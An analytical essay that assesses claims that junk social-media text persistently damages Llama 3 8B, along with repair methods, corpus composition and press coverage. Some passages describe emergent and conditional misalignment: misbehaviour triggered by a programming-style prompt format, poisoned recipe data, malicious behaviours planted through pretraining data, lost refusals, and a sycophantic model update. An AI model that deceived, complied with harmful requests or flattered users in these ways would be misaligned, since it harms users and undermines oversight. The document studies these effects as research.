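Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama 3 8B after training it only on M1 junk, the short viral tweets. They first had the damaged model revise its answers in response to criticism, then trained it further on instructions or cleaner text. None of this restored the base model's scores, so they called the damage "persistent". But a model can fail a test while keeping the ability it measures, and other researchers have restored some lost behaviours with as few as ten examples. How well the failed repairs support the conclusion that the damage is persistent depends on how strong they were and what the model had lost.

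### Correcting answers without retraining

Xing and colleagues tested whether reminding Llama to reason before answering would restore its accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions, as it should if the junk text had broken only that habit. A critic model checked each response for failures such as missing reasoning or a missing plan, a short program turned the findings into a written critique, and Llama revised its answer. The researchers repeated this cycle several times.

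When the damaged Llama critiqued its own answers, it skipped reasoning less often but gave more wrong answers than it did without critique. Writing out some reasoning was therefore not enough to restore accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini provided the critiques instead, accuracy improved, and after six rounds Llama skipped reasoning about as rarely as the base model did.

However, GPT-4o-mini's critiques also identified particular errors of fact and logic, so Llama received help with the science itself. The undamaged base model it was compared with received no critiques. The fall in thought-skipping may also overstate the recovery, because the critiques called for numbered steps and the classifier that counted failures checked for them. Llama could therefore lower its failure count just by adopting that layout.

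A cleaner test would give the junk, control and base models the same few worked examples in the prompt, or write the first line of a plan for them, and then compare their accuracy. If the junk model caught up, that would mean it can still reason and only needs a stronger cue. Xing and colleagues report no such test.

### More instructions and cleaner text

Xing and colleagues also tried three kinds of further training. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 Alpaca examples to all 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They trained other copies of the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, a cleaned web text dataset, or up to 1.2 million tokens of M1 control tweets, and then instruction-tuned them. The larger instruction set helped more than either C4 or the control tweets.

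The best repaired models were still 17.3 points from the baseline on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, 9 on RULER (the long-text tests) and 17.4 on AdvBench (the harmful requests). If this baseline is the base model from the main results, the gaps imply the following scores.

| Test | Base model | After M1 junk | After the best repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | 77.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 14% |
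| RULER | 93.9 | 71.0 | 84.9 | 61% |
| AdvBench risk (lower is safer) | 61.4 | 88.8 | 78.8 | 36% |

The repairs recovered most of the lost performance on long texts, about a third of the lost refusals, and very little of the lost reasoning ability. Describing the damage with a single word such as "persistent" obscures these differences.

The base model is also too demanding a target for some of the repairs. When Xing and colleagues trained a healthy Llama on 1.22 million tokens of C4, its score on the chain-of-thought test fell from 77.2% to 66.6%, so further training on C4 could hardly be expected to bring a damaged copy back up to 77.2%. The best repaired model is 6.7 points below the healthy model trained on C4, compared with 17.3 points below the base model. On AdvBench, it differs from the healthy model trained on C4 by only 3.6 points.

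The same problem affects the instruction-tuning repair. The base model received 5,000 Alpaca examples and the repaired model 50,000, so they differ in their tuning as well as in their exposure to junk tweets. Ten times as many Alpaca examples might have raised or lowered the base model's scores. Measuring how much of the gap between the two comes from the tweets would require giving the base and control models the full 50,000 examples too.

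### What the first round of tuning restored

An ablation, an experiment that leaves out one step of a procedure, shows more clearly what instruction tuning can repair. Xing and colleagues tested the M1 models before and after the standard tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The last column gives their baseline for this experiment, which is probably Meta's original release and has the same value with and without tuning.

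| Test | Tweets | Before tuning | After tuning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Junk | 29.6 | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| RULER | Control | 80.7 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| ARC-Easy | Junk | 65.3 | 72.1 | 81.4 |
| ARC-Easy | Control | 71.6 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, no chain of thought | Junk | 36.6 | 40.9 | 53.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, no chain of thought | Control | 41.8 | 48.0 | 53.2 |

On RULER, tuning closed most of the gap between the junk and control models. The Alpaca examples average fewer than 120 tokens, including the request, so they could not have taught Llama to find facts in a 4,096-token text. The model must have kept much of that skill and become able to use it again once it was following instructions.

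The gap instead grew on the science questions, by about two points on ARC-Challenge and one on ARC-Easy. Xing and colleagues infer that the junk caused an inherent loss of ability, in addition to a failure to follow instructions. The scoring method gives this some support, because the program they used normally marks ARC by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. A model can therefore do well on ARC without producing an answer in the right format, whereas RULER requires it to write the answer.

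The widening is weak evidence, because scores for the same condition can differ by more than that between experiments. For example, the tuned control model scores 79.3% on ARC-Easy in this experiment but 75.6% in the main results. The ablation does show that tuning closed most of the gap on long texts but left the gap on science questions open. Tuning raised both models' scores on ARC-Challenge, but the control model recovered about half of its loss and the junk model only about a quarter.

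### Whether "persistent" follows

Xing and colleagues used Alpaca and C4 to test whether general training would repair the model. This was a reasonable choice, because examples close to the tests might have raised its scores without restoring its broader abilities. The results support the limited conclusion that the damage outlasted modest amounts of ordinary training. Xing and colleagues go beyond this when they describe the damage as "deeply internalized".

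Alpaca is poorly suited to repairing the main fault, Llama's tendency to answer without reasoning. Another language model wrote Alpaca's answers, and most are short, so training on them could reinforce that tendency. A fairer attempt would use examples that work through a problem before giving the answer.

Alpaca contains little that would restore refusals. Qi and colleagues found that tuning on it makes safe assistants more compliant with harmful requests, so even a partial improvement in the junk-trained Llama on AdvBench is a little surprising. Nobody has reported tuning that model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

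The repair was also small compared with the training that had made Llama an assistant. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, say that safety training alone typically uses more than 100,000 examples. The model's RULER score was still improving when the repair ended because Alpaca had no more examples. The score was about 60 points from the baseline without tuning, 20 after 5,000 examples and 9 after 50,000.

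A stronger method would be to have the original model answer a large and varied set of questions, showing its reasoning, and train the damaged copy on those answers. Comparing how quickly the damaged copy and a much weaker model learn from them would help to show whether the damaged copy was recovering an old ability or learning a new one. Until someone tries this, Alpaca and C4 may have failed because of the limits of those two datasets as much as because the damage is hard to reverse.

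### Abilities that are erased and abilities that are hidden

An ability that a model seems to have lost may be gone or only hidden, and a hidden one should be much easier to restore. Researchers tell the two apart by changing the prompt, as Kotha and colleagues (2024) did, by retraining the model briefly, or by undoing part of the change to its weights.

Zheng and colleagues designed a test of whether retraining can restore a model's lost accuracy without teaching it the answers again. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university, and pretrained a model on half of them. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

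They then retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the facts being tested, so a model that had lost them would have scored near zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retraining began during those first 150 steps, and 96% when it began at the end of the new training. It had kept the facts but lost the ability to use them to answer the questions, which they call "spurious forgetting".

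A small amount of training also restored lost refusals. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity, and its safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests, paired with refusals written by the original model, raised the score to about 99%. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model in the Twitter experiment, on eight tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on some of them fell sharply, occasionally to zero, and rebounded during later training on other tasks.

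*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes this reversibility to "shallow alignment", meaning a model's adaptation to a task mostly affects the first few tokens of its response. Thought-skipping could work similarly, since those tokens largely determine whether a response begins with reasoning or with an answer.

### Undoing one part of the change

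*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* examines how new training can hide old knowledge. The researchers pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from B's list. The model's recall of A's details collapsed, then partly recovered even though no one from A reappeared in the training data, and finally declined slowly and permanently.

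To explain this, they split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the list of scores for all possible next tokens after $t$ steps, $c(t)$ is the average change over all the old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change, specific to one fact. The new training raised the scores of everything on B's list, so the right answers for A scored below wrong ones. In a simplified version of the model, though, most of the right answers still ranked first among the answers on A's list. When the researchers subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared, because the shared change had hidden the facts without erasing them. The slow decline remained, because the changes specific to each fact were gradually erasing it.

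They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. For each weight matrix, they compared the weights before and after training on new facts and wrote the difference as a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Subtracting the largest component, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, from every matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size restored none. The edit lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its recall of new facts was the same.

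Recall of the old facts recovered without any editing as training went on when the new facts were about invented people, whose details were random, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product is a clue to its maker, so the shared change kept helping the model and training did not undo it.

Tweets probably resemble the products in this respect, because a shift toward short, casual text helps the model predict nearly every tweet. If the same mechanism applies to style, more training on tweets would not restore Llama's old skills, but removing the shared part of the change might. Meta has published the original weights, so the test would take little compute. However, the existing evidence concerns single facts in one small pretrained model, and the ability to reason through a science question may be stored differently.

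Llama's two main losses look different so far. Much of the ability it lost on long texts was hidden rather than erased, since a few thousand unrelated examples restored it. The ability it lost on science questions could be hidden or erased, because nobody has tried a repair aimed at the model's failure to reason.

### How fast emergent misalignment reverses

Some of the fastest recorded recoveries are from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that models can acquire from training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%, or one ambiguous answer. The researchers describe the 35 steps as 120 examples, although 35 batches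 of four would make 140.

Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after the same number of steps. However, the model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully reversing the original training. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers warn that their result doesn't mean light training can fix every kind of misaligned behaviour.

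Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a stronger reason for caution. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests of misalignment. But even after all 10,000 examples, they gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure programming tasks.

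Mixing good data with the bad had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt used the programming format (31.2% for GPT-4.1). In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

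Anyone who claims to have repaired a junk-trained Llama should therefore test it on prompts that look like tweets as well as on plain questions. Models trained on a mixture of junk and high-quality text need the same test. When junk was defined by M2, the content rule, making a fifth of the training text high-quality removed most of Llama's losses on the standard tests, but Xing and colleagues did not check whether the losses returned on prompts that look like tweets.

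The form of the repair data matters too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the second round did make the model misaligned again. The effect of this correction on the speed of realignment is unclear, because the abstract reports that rapid realignment largely disappeared, while the main text still describes the model realigning soon afterwards. Alpaca's short answers could plausibly have affected the Twitter repairs.

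Pretraining can have effects that are harder to remove. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the effects of pretraining on text about AI persisted through post-training. In a 2024 experiment cited by Xing and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues implanted malicious behaviours by manipulating just 0.1% of the pretraining data, and these also persisted through post-training.

### Replay

Preventing the loss is usually easier than repairing it, and replay has the best measured results. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second term to the training loss:

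$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{original}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{current}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on the new text. The second measures how far the model's predictions on a sample of older text have moved from those of a frozen copy made before training. It is zero if the predictions haven't changed, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The model itself can generate the older text, which is useful because most developers keep their original corpus private. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the special marker that opens a document, it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a report on a medical trial and a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general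 knowledge, including ARC-Challenge. Ordinary training lowered the scores. Adding the second term almost eliminated the drop, whether the older text came from the model or from Olmo 3's public corpus.

In this experiment, a simpler form of replay, which used Olmo 3's text with the ordinary next-token loss, made Llama forget more than it did with no replay. The researchers suggest that the model was then learning a second unfamiliar collection of text on top of the first. This may explain why C4 was a weak remedy in the Twitter experiment. Xing and colleagues used the same loss there on a corpus that was clean but not Llama's own, so nothing in the training kept the model close to its earlier behaviour.

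Replay cannot fully prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two small English models on Spanish. The one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle for Llama 3 8B, since a million tokens of tweets would take up only a tiny part of the model's memory.

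Zheng and colleagues had less success with replay that used generated text. In their tests with invented people, accuracy on the old task was 11% after ordinary training and at most 22% with several standard methods, including generated replay. Keeping a fifth of the real old data worked well. Neither team tested the other's version, so the difference from Marek and colleagues' results may come from the strength of the penalty or the quality of the generated examples.

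### Smaller and more selective updates

A lower learning rate reduced Llama's losses in the Twitter experiment, but the model also learned less from the tweets. Other studies have also found that higher rates cause more forgetting, including one on continual pretraining by Ibrahim and colleagues (2024). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, which cites that study, found that part of the extra forgetting is reversible, because a higher rate deepened the temporary collapse.

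To measure how much a low learning rate slows training, Marek and colleagues trained each model until it reached the same loss on the new text. Lower rates reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns, but halving the rate eventually doubled the number of steps needed. With replay, they could use a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that high rates usually cause.

Developers can also update only part of the network. Zheng and colleagues found that the early steps of new training did most to undo what the model had learned of the old task in the layers nearest the input. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, twice the result of the next best method but still far below the original score.

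*A Deafening Silence* proposes a change at the other end of the network, in the output embeddings of tokens that the new text rarely uses. The standard optimiser, Adam, updates each weight by roughly

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A token that never appears in the new text receives a tiny gradient at every step, always pushing its probability down. Suppose that gradient is $10^{-7}$ and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$. The fraction is then about 0.9, so the weight moves almost as far as if the gradient were large. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ shrinks the fraction to 0.001. The researchers propose making this change only for the output layer, which requires no old data.

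Choosing better training text prevents the damage. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) tests a selection method called RISE on a pool of 50,000 samples modelled on the Twitter experiment, 90% of them junk. Of the 5,000 samples that RISE ranked highest, 87.6% were good, compared with 65.1% for a rival method and about 10% for random selection. A developer would still have to decide what counts as good before using such a method.

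### Averaging, steering and going back

Weight averaging mixes the damaged model with the original:

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{damaged}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the merged model keeps half of every change from the new training. This could work well if the old skills return sooner than the new learning disappears, but there is little evidence that it does. Model merging was one of the methods that reached at most 22% in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, and nobody has reported averaging the junk-trained Llama with Meta's release.

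Steering changes a model's activations instead of its weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched four openly released models for features that misaligned training strengthens, such as ones for sarcasm and deception (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Suppressing a single feature brought misaligned models' rate of bad answers nearly back to what it was before that training, while strengthening one in a model that wasn't misaligned made it give bad answers up to 62% of the time. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, a developer would have to apply it every time the model runs.

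Preventative steering applies the same idea during training. The developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations while the model learns, so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait, and removes it afterwards. Penalties on such directions have had mixed results. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one mild penalty stopped working in the second pass through the data, and another failed because the model began to express the trait along other directions. Removing the directions completely still worked through a second pass. All these results concern character, and using the method against thought-skipping would first require finding a direction for it.

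The surest repair is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at an earlier step. This removes all the damage, but also everything the model has learned since. Stopping training at the right moment can avoid that loss. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became broadly misaligned, but at step 8 they had already learned the task and still behaved well elsewhere. Where no such moment existed, stopping after 75% to 87% of the progress on the task still produced an aligned model.

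Nearly all of Llama's losses on long texts occurred in the first of three passes through the tweets, so a developer would have to save and test checkpoints within that pass to catch them early. Ordinary tests may also detect damage late. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

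## What is known about real corpora and deployed models

The Twitter experiment used only tweets for the last part of Llama 3 8B's next-token training. Whether commercial models face a similar risk depends on how much such text their developers use and when in training they use it. Public documents cover this fairly well for a few open models but hardly at all for the chatbots most people use.

### How much social text real corpora contain

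The junk set of 1.22 million tokens is tiny compared with a full training run. *OLMo 2*'s two smaller models trained on four trillion tokens and its largest on six trillion, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The whole junk set would make up about one token in five million if it were mixed into six trillion tokens. Xing and colleagues write that they did not aim to simulate pretraining from scratch, and that their junk percentages are experimental doses, not estimates of what the internet contains. They are concerned with continual pretraining, where a developer may use newly collected text from a single source, with no other data to dilute it.

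To show that social text is common in training corpora, they calculate that "social- and user-generated-content-style components" make up 17.24% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. They don't list the components, but the published weights of five of the Pile's 22 sources add up to exactly that figure: OpenWebText2 (10.01%), Stack Exchange (5.13%), chat logs from Ubuntu users (0.88%), Hacker News (0.62%) and YouTube subtitles (0.60%). If those are the five, most of the 17.24% isn't social media, because OpenWebText2 consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for, and Stack Exchange is mostly technical questions and answers. None of the 22 sources is Twitter. Longpre and colleagues classed only about 1% of the same corpus as social text.

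The share of social media text in newer open corpora varies with their purpose. In the six-trillion-token mix for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 76.1% from Common Crawl's web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from code. Any separate collection of social posts could therefore make up at most about 3.4%, although the web pages surely include some forums and comment threads. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a 60-billion-token mixture for small research models, with 11.9% from Reddit.

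Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it could yield enough text to matter at pretraining scale. They think small but valuable sources are better saved for midtraining, the shorter stage that follows. A small bad source could probably do more harm in midtraining than in pretraining, but developers also choose midtraining text more carefully.

Twitter could supply far more than 1.22 million tokens. Xing and colleagues cite an estimate of 500 million tweets a day. At 30 tokens each, the median in their data, a year of tweets would be about 5.5 trillion tokens, nearly as much as Olmo 3's entire mix. The developer with the easiest access is xAI, which makes the Grok models. According to X's help pages, xAI may train on users' public posts, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into the practice in April 2025. We can't tell from this permission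 how many posts xAI kept or at what stage it used them.

Other closed developers disclose little more. OpenAI withheld details of how it built its dataset from the GPT-4 technical report (2023), and Xing and colleagues note that training mixtures are often proprietary. A commercial model could have gone through a late training stage dominated by social media posts without outsiders knowing, though there is no public evidence that one has.

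### Measuring machine-written text

The other common worry about using the web as training data is text written by language models, which researchers have measured more thoroughly. The best-known series comes from the marketing agency Graphite, which sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and sorted them by publication date. Mainly machine-written articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The share has been close to half since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented the same numbers as reassuring.

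Two later studies also used Common Crawl, sampling pages of every kind, old and new. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, checked English pages for the Pew Research Center. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages. Both studies counted pages that AI had edited as well as pages it had written.

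| Study | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |

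The "over a third" figure needs careful interpretation. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these pages aren't a random subset of the web.

Graphite's series is flat, while Visokay and colleagues find that the total share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before that. Both can be right, because Graphite counts only newly published articles. But if a constant half of new pages were machine-written, the total share would rise more and more slowly toward half. The acceleration suggests that AI is still spreading among the kinds of page Graphite leaves out, or that sites are adding pages faster.

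### How far to trust the detectors

Detectors work in two main ways. Some are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and machine writing, such as Open Pangram, which both of the larger studies used. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Either kind makes two sorts of error. If a share $\pi$ of pages is machine-written, and the detector flags a share $\sigma$ of those and a share $\alpha$ of human pages, the share it flags overall is

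$$f=\pi\sigma+(1-\pi)\alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{f-\alpha}{\sigma-\alpha}$$

Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate, $\alpha$, from pages published before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. Graphite found rates below 2% for its three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks). Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram's threshold to give a 1% rate on test data, yet it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These errors clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. When the researchers ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, it flagged two, whereas Open Pangram had flagged 1,593.

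Machine-written pages that detectors miss are harder to count, because nobody has a labeled sample of machine-written pages from the web. Graphite had three recent models write articles from summaries and found that its detectors missed an average of 2% or less. Epoch AI, a research organisation, got similar results with simple prompts. But when it gave the models five passages by a real author and asked for the same style, three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the output, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Graphite's figure is probably too low if many publishers disguise their machine-written articles.

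Pew's figure for English pages is 10%, less than a third of the 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues, and detector error can't explain the gap. In Pew's data, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues put its sensitivity to fully machine-written English at roughly 0.725. Correcting for both error rates raises Pew's figure only to $(0.10-0.01)/(0.725-0.01)$, or 12.6%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have had to miss about 72% of the machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues used a looser threshold and excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, which may account for part of the difference. For now, the share of English pages that AI wrote or edited could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

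Graphite also stands to gain from a bleak picture of online writing because the agency sells AI-powered search optimisation, as the newsletter Stat Significant points out in *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?*. In *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?*, GPTZero, which makes one of the detectors, describes itself as a partner in the study. Graphite published its classifications but withheld the web addresses, so no one else can run another detector on the same articles. The Pew figure for dated pages is independent of Graphite and makes it plausible that a large share of new pages is AI-written.

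### From the web to the training set

These percentages don't measure the share of machine-written text in a training corpus. Developers discard most of the text they collect, and nobody has published a measurement of how much machine-written text gets through the filters of a current commercial model. The data pool behind *DataComp-LM* stops before 2023, so corpora built from it contain almost no machine-written text.

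AI text is also more common on less prominent websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank, which measures how many important sites link to a site. AI had written or edited 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked sites, 11.6% on the highest-ranked and only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The two lowest of six tiers supplied almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text. A developer who favours high-ranked or institutional sites would take in much less of this text than one who samples pages at random, and Visokay and colleagues say any contribution to model collapse depends on how developers weight sites.

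Machine-written text also differs from the junk in the Twitter experiment. A long article that a model wrote and nobody read is more like M1's control posts than its short, viral junk posts. The growth of machine-written pages is therefore weak evidence about whether real models are exposed to the kind of text that harmed Llama.

### Has a deployed model declined?

Users have complained since at least 2023 that chatbots were getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, seemed to confirm this in July 2023. Its first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, but every number in the test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested composite numbers, and argued that the model had mostly switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime". Another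 of the paper's tests counted working code as a failure because the June model had begun to put formatting marks around it.

After adding composite numbers, Chen and colleagues still found a fall from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June model responding less well to chain-of-thought prompts. The result is not evidence about training text, because they had no information about what OpenAI had changed, though it looks a little like thought-skipping. It does show that a model's behaviour can change considerably between versions with the same name. Both versions are now long out of date.

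Developers have since attributed some real declines to causes other than poor text. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users. The company traced the flattery partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That September, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs for weeks of intermittently poor answers from its Claude models. A user who notices worse answers can't tell causes like these from a change in the training data.

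Meanwhile, the best models have kept improving. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. This is strong evidence against a general decline in the abilities of leading models. It can't rule out a hidden cost of poor text, because the index measures only the net result:

$$\Delta S=\Delta G-\Delta C$$

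Here $\Delta S$ is the change in score, $\Delta G$ is the gain from better methods, more compute and better text, and $\Delta C$ is any additional loss from poor text. A rise of 17 points could come from a gain of 17 and no loss, or from a gain of 20 and a loss of 3. An index of ability doesn't measure refusals, so it can rise while they weaken.

To find $\Delta C$, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the suspect text. These runs can be smaller than a full training run. Ettinger and colleagues made a 150-billion-token version of the Olmo 3 mix for experiments, and large developers could run this comparison on their own mixtures.

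### What a "cognitive health check" would measure

Xing and colleagues recommend routine "cognitive health checks" for deployed models, but they don't specify the tests, how often to run them, or how large a drop in performance should cause concern. In practice, such a check would be a regression test, a standard method in software development. The developer asks the model the same questions before and after each update and looks for answers that got worse.

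Comparing answers question by question makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, of which $b$ go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. The change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

$$\Delta=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If a model newly missed 100 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions and newly answered 60 correctly, its score would fall by 3.4 points with a standard error of 1.1, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's 15-point gap between junk and control would be unmistakable, but a one-point fall could easily go unnoticed.

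The check should cover more than accuracy. It should include the share of answers that contain no reasoning, which is easy to count and was the clearest change in Llama's errors. Long-text tests should be harder than RULER was for Qwen3, so that they can detect a decline in a strong model. The check should also include harmful requests and, as the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest, some prompts that resemble the new training text.

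Large developers already do much of this. Their system cards for major models usually report scores for reasoning and coding, and how often the model complies with harmful requests. But a system card describes a model at launch, often comparing it with a predecessor that differs in many ways, and smaller updates may not have one. Tests can also miss problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's standard tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had good results, and Anthropic's tests did not detect the problems its users were reporting.

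A health check also can't show what caused a decline. If scores fell after an update that included social posts, the developer would still need a control model trained on other text to tell whether the posts caused the drop. The checks are still worth running, because a decline matters to users whatever its cause.

### What the press accounts got wrong

In the Twitter experiment, Xing and colleagues trained their own copies of openly released models, so the models that Meta and Alibaba distribute were unaffected. Some reports made the experiment sound like a finding about chatbots already in use. Texas A&M Stories, for example, opens with humans and AI models that "roam the internet" and encounter junk. When a chatbot searches the web, a bad page can spoil the answer it is writing, but only training changes its weights.

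The same article illustrates the loss of refusals with a question about how to ruin someone's reputation. The original model declined to answer, but the junk-trained model suggested spreading lies. The example has no control, and training on ordinary web text also made Llama more compliant.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that the researchers tried to repair the models with "higher-quality human-written data", but the instruction set was Alpaca, whose answers came from another language model. He also warned that companies may need health checks "or else risk a full-blown safety crisis". None of the paper's experiments involved a deployed system, so they can't be used to estimate that risk.

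Readers could also conclude that the damage is permanent. One of the lead researchers told Texas A&M Stories that performance is "very hard to recover", which is a stronger claim than the paper's current conclusion that the damage persists after further tuning "at the scales we tested". Anyone who still has the original weights can go back to them.
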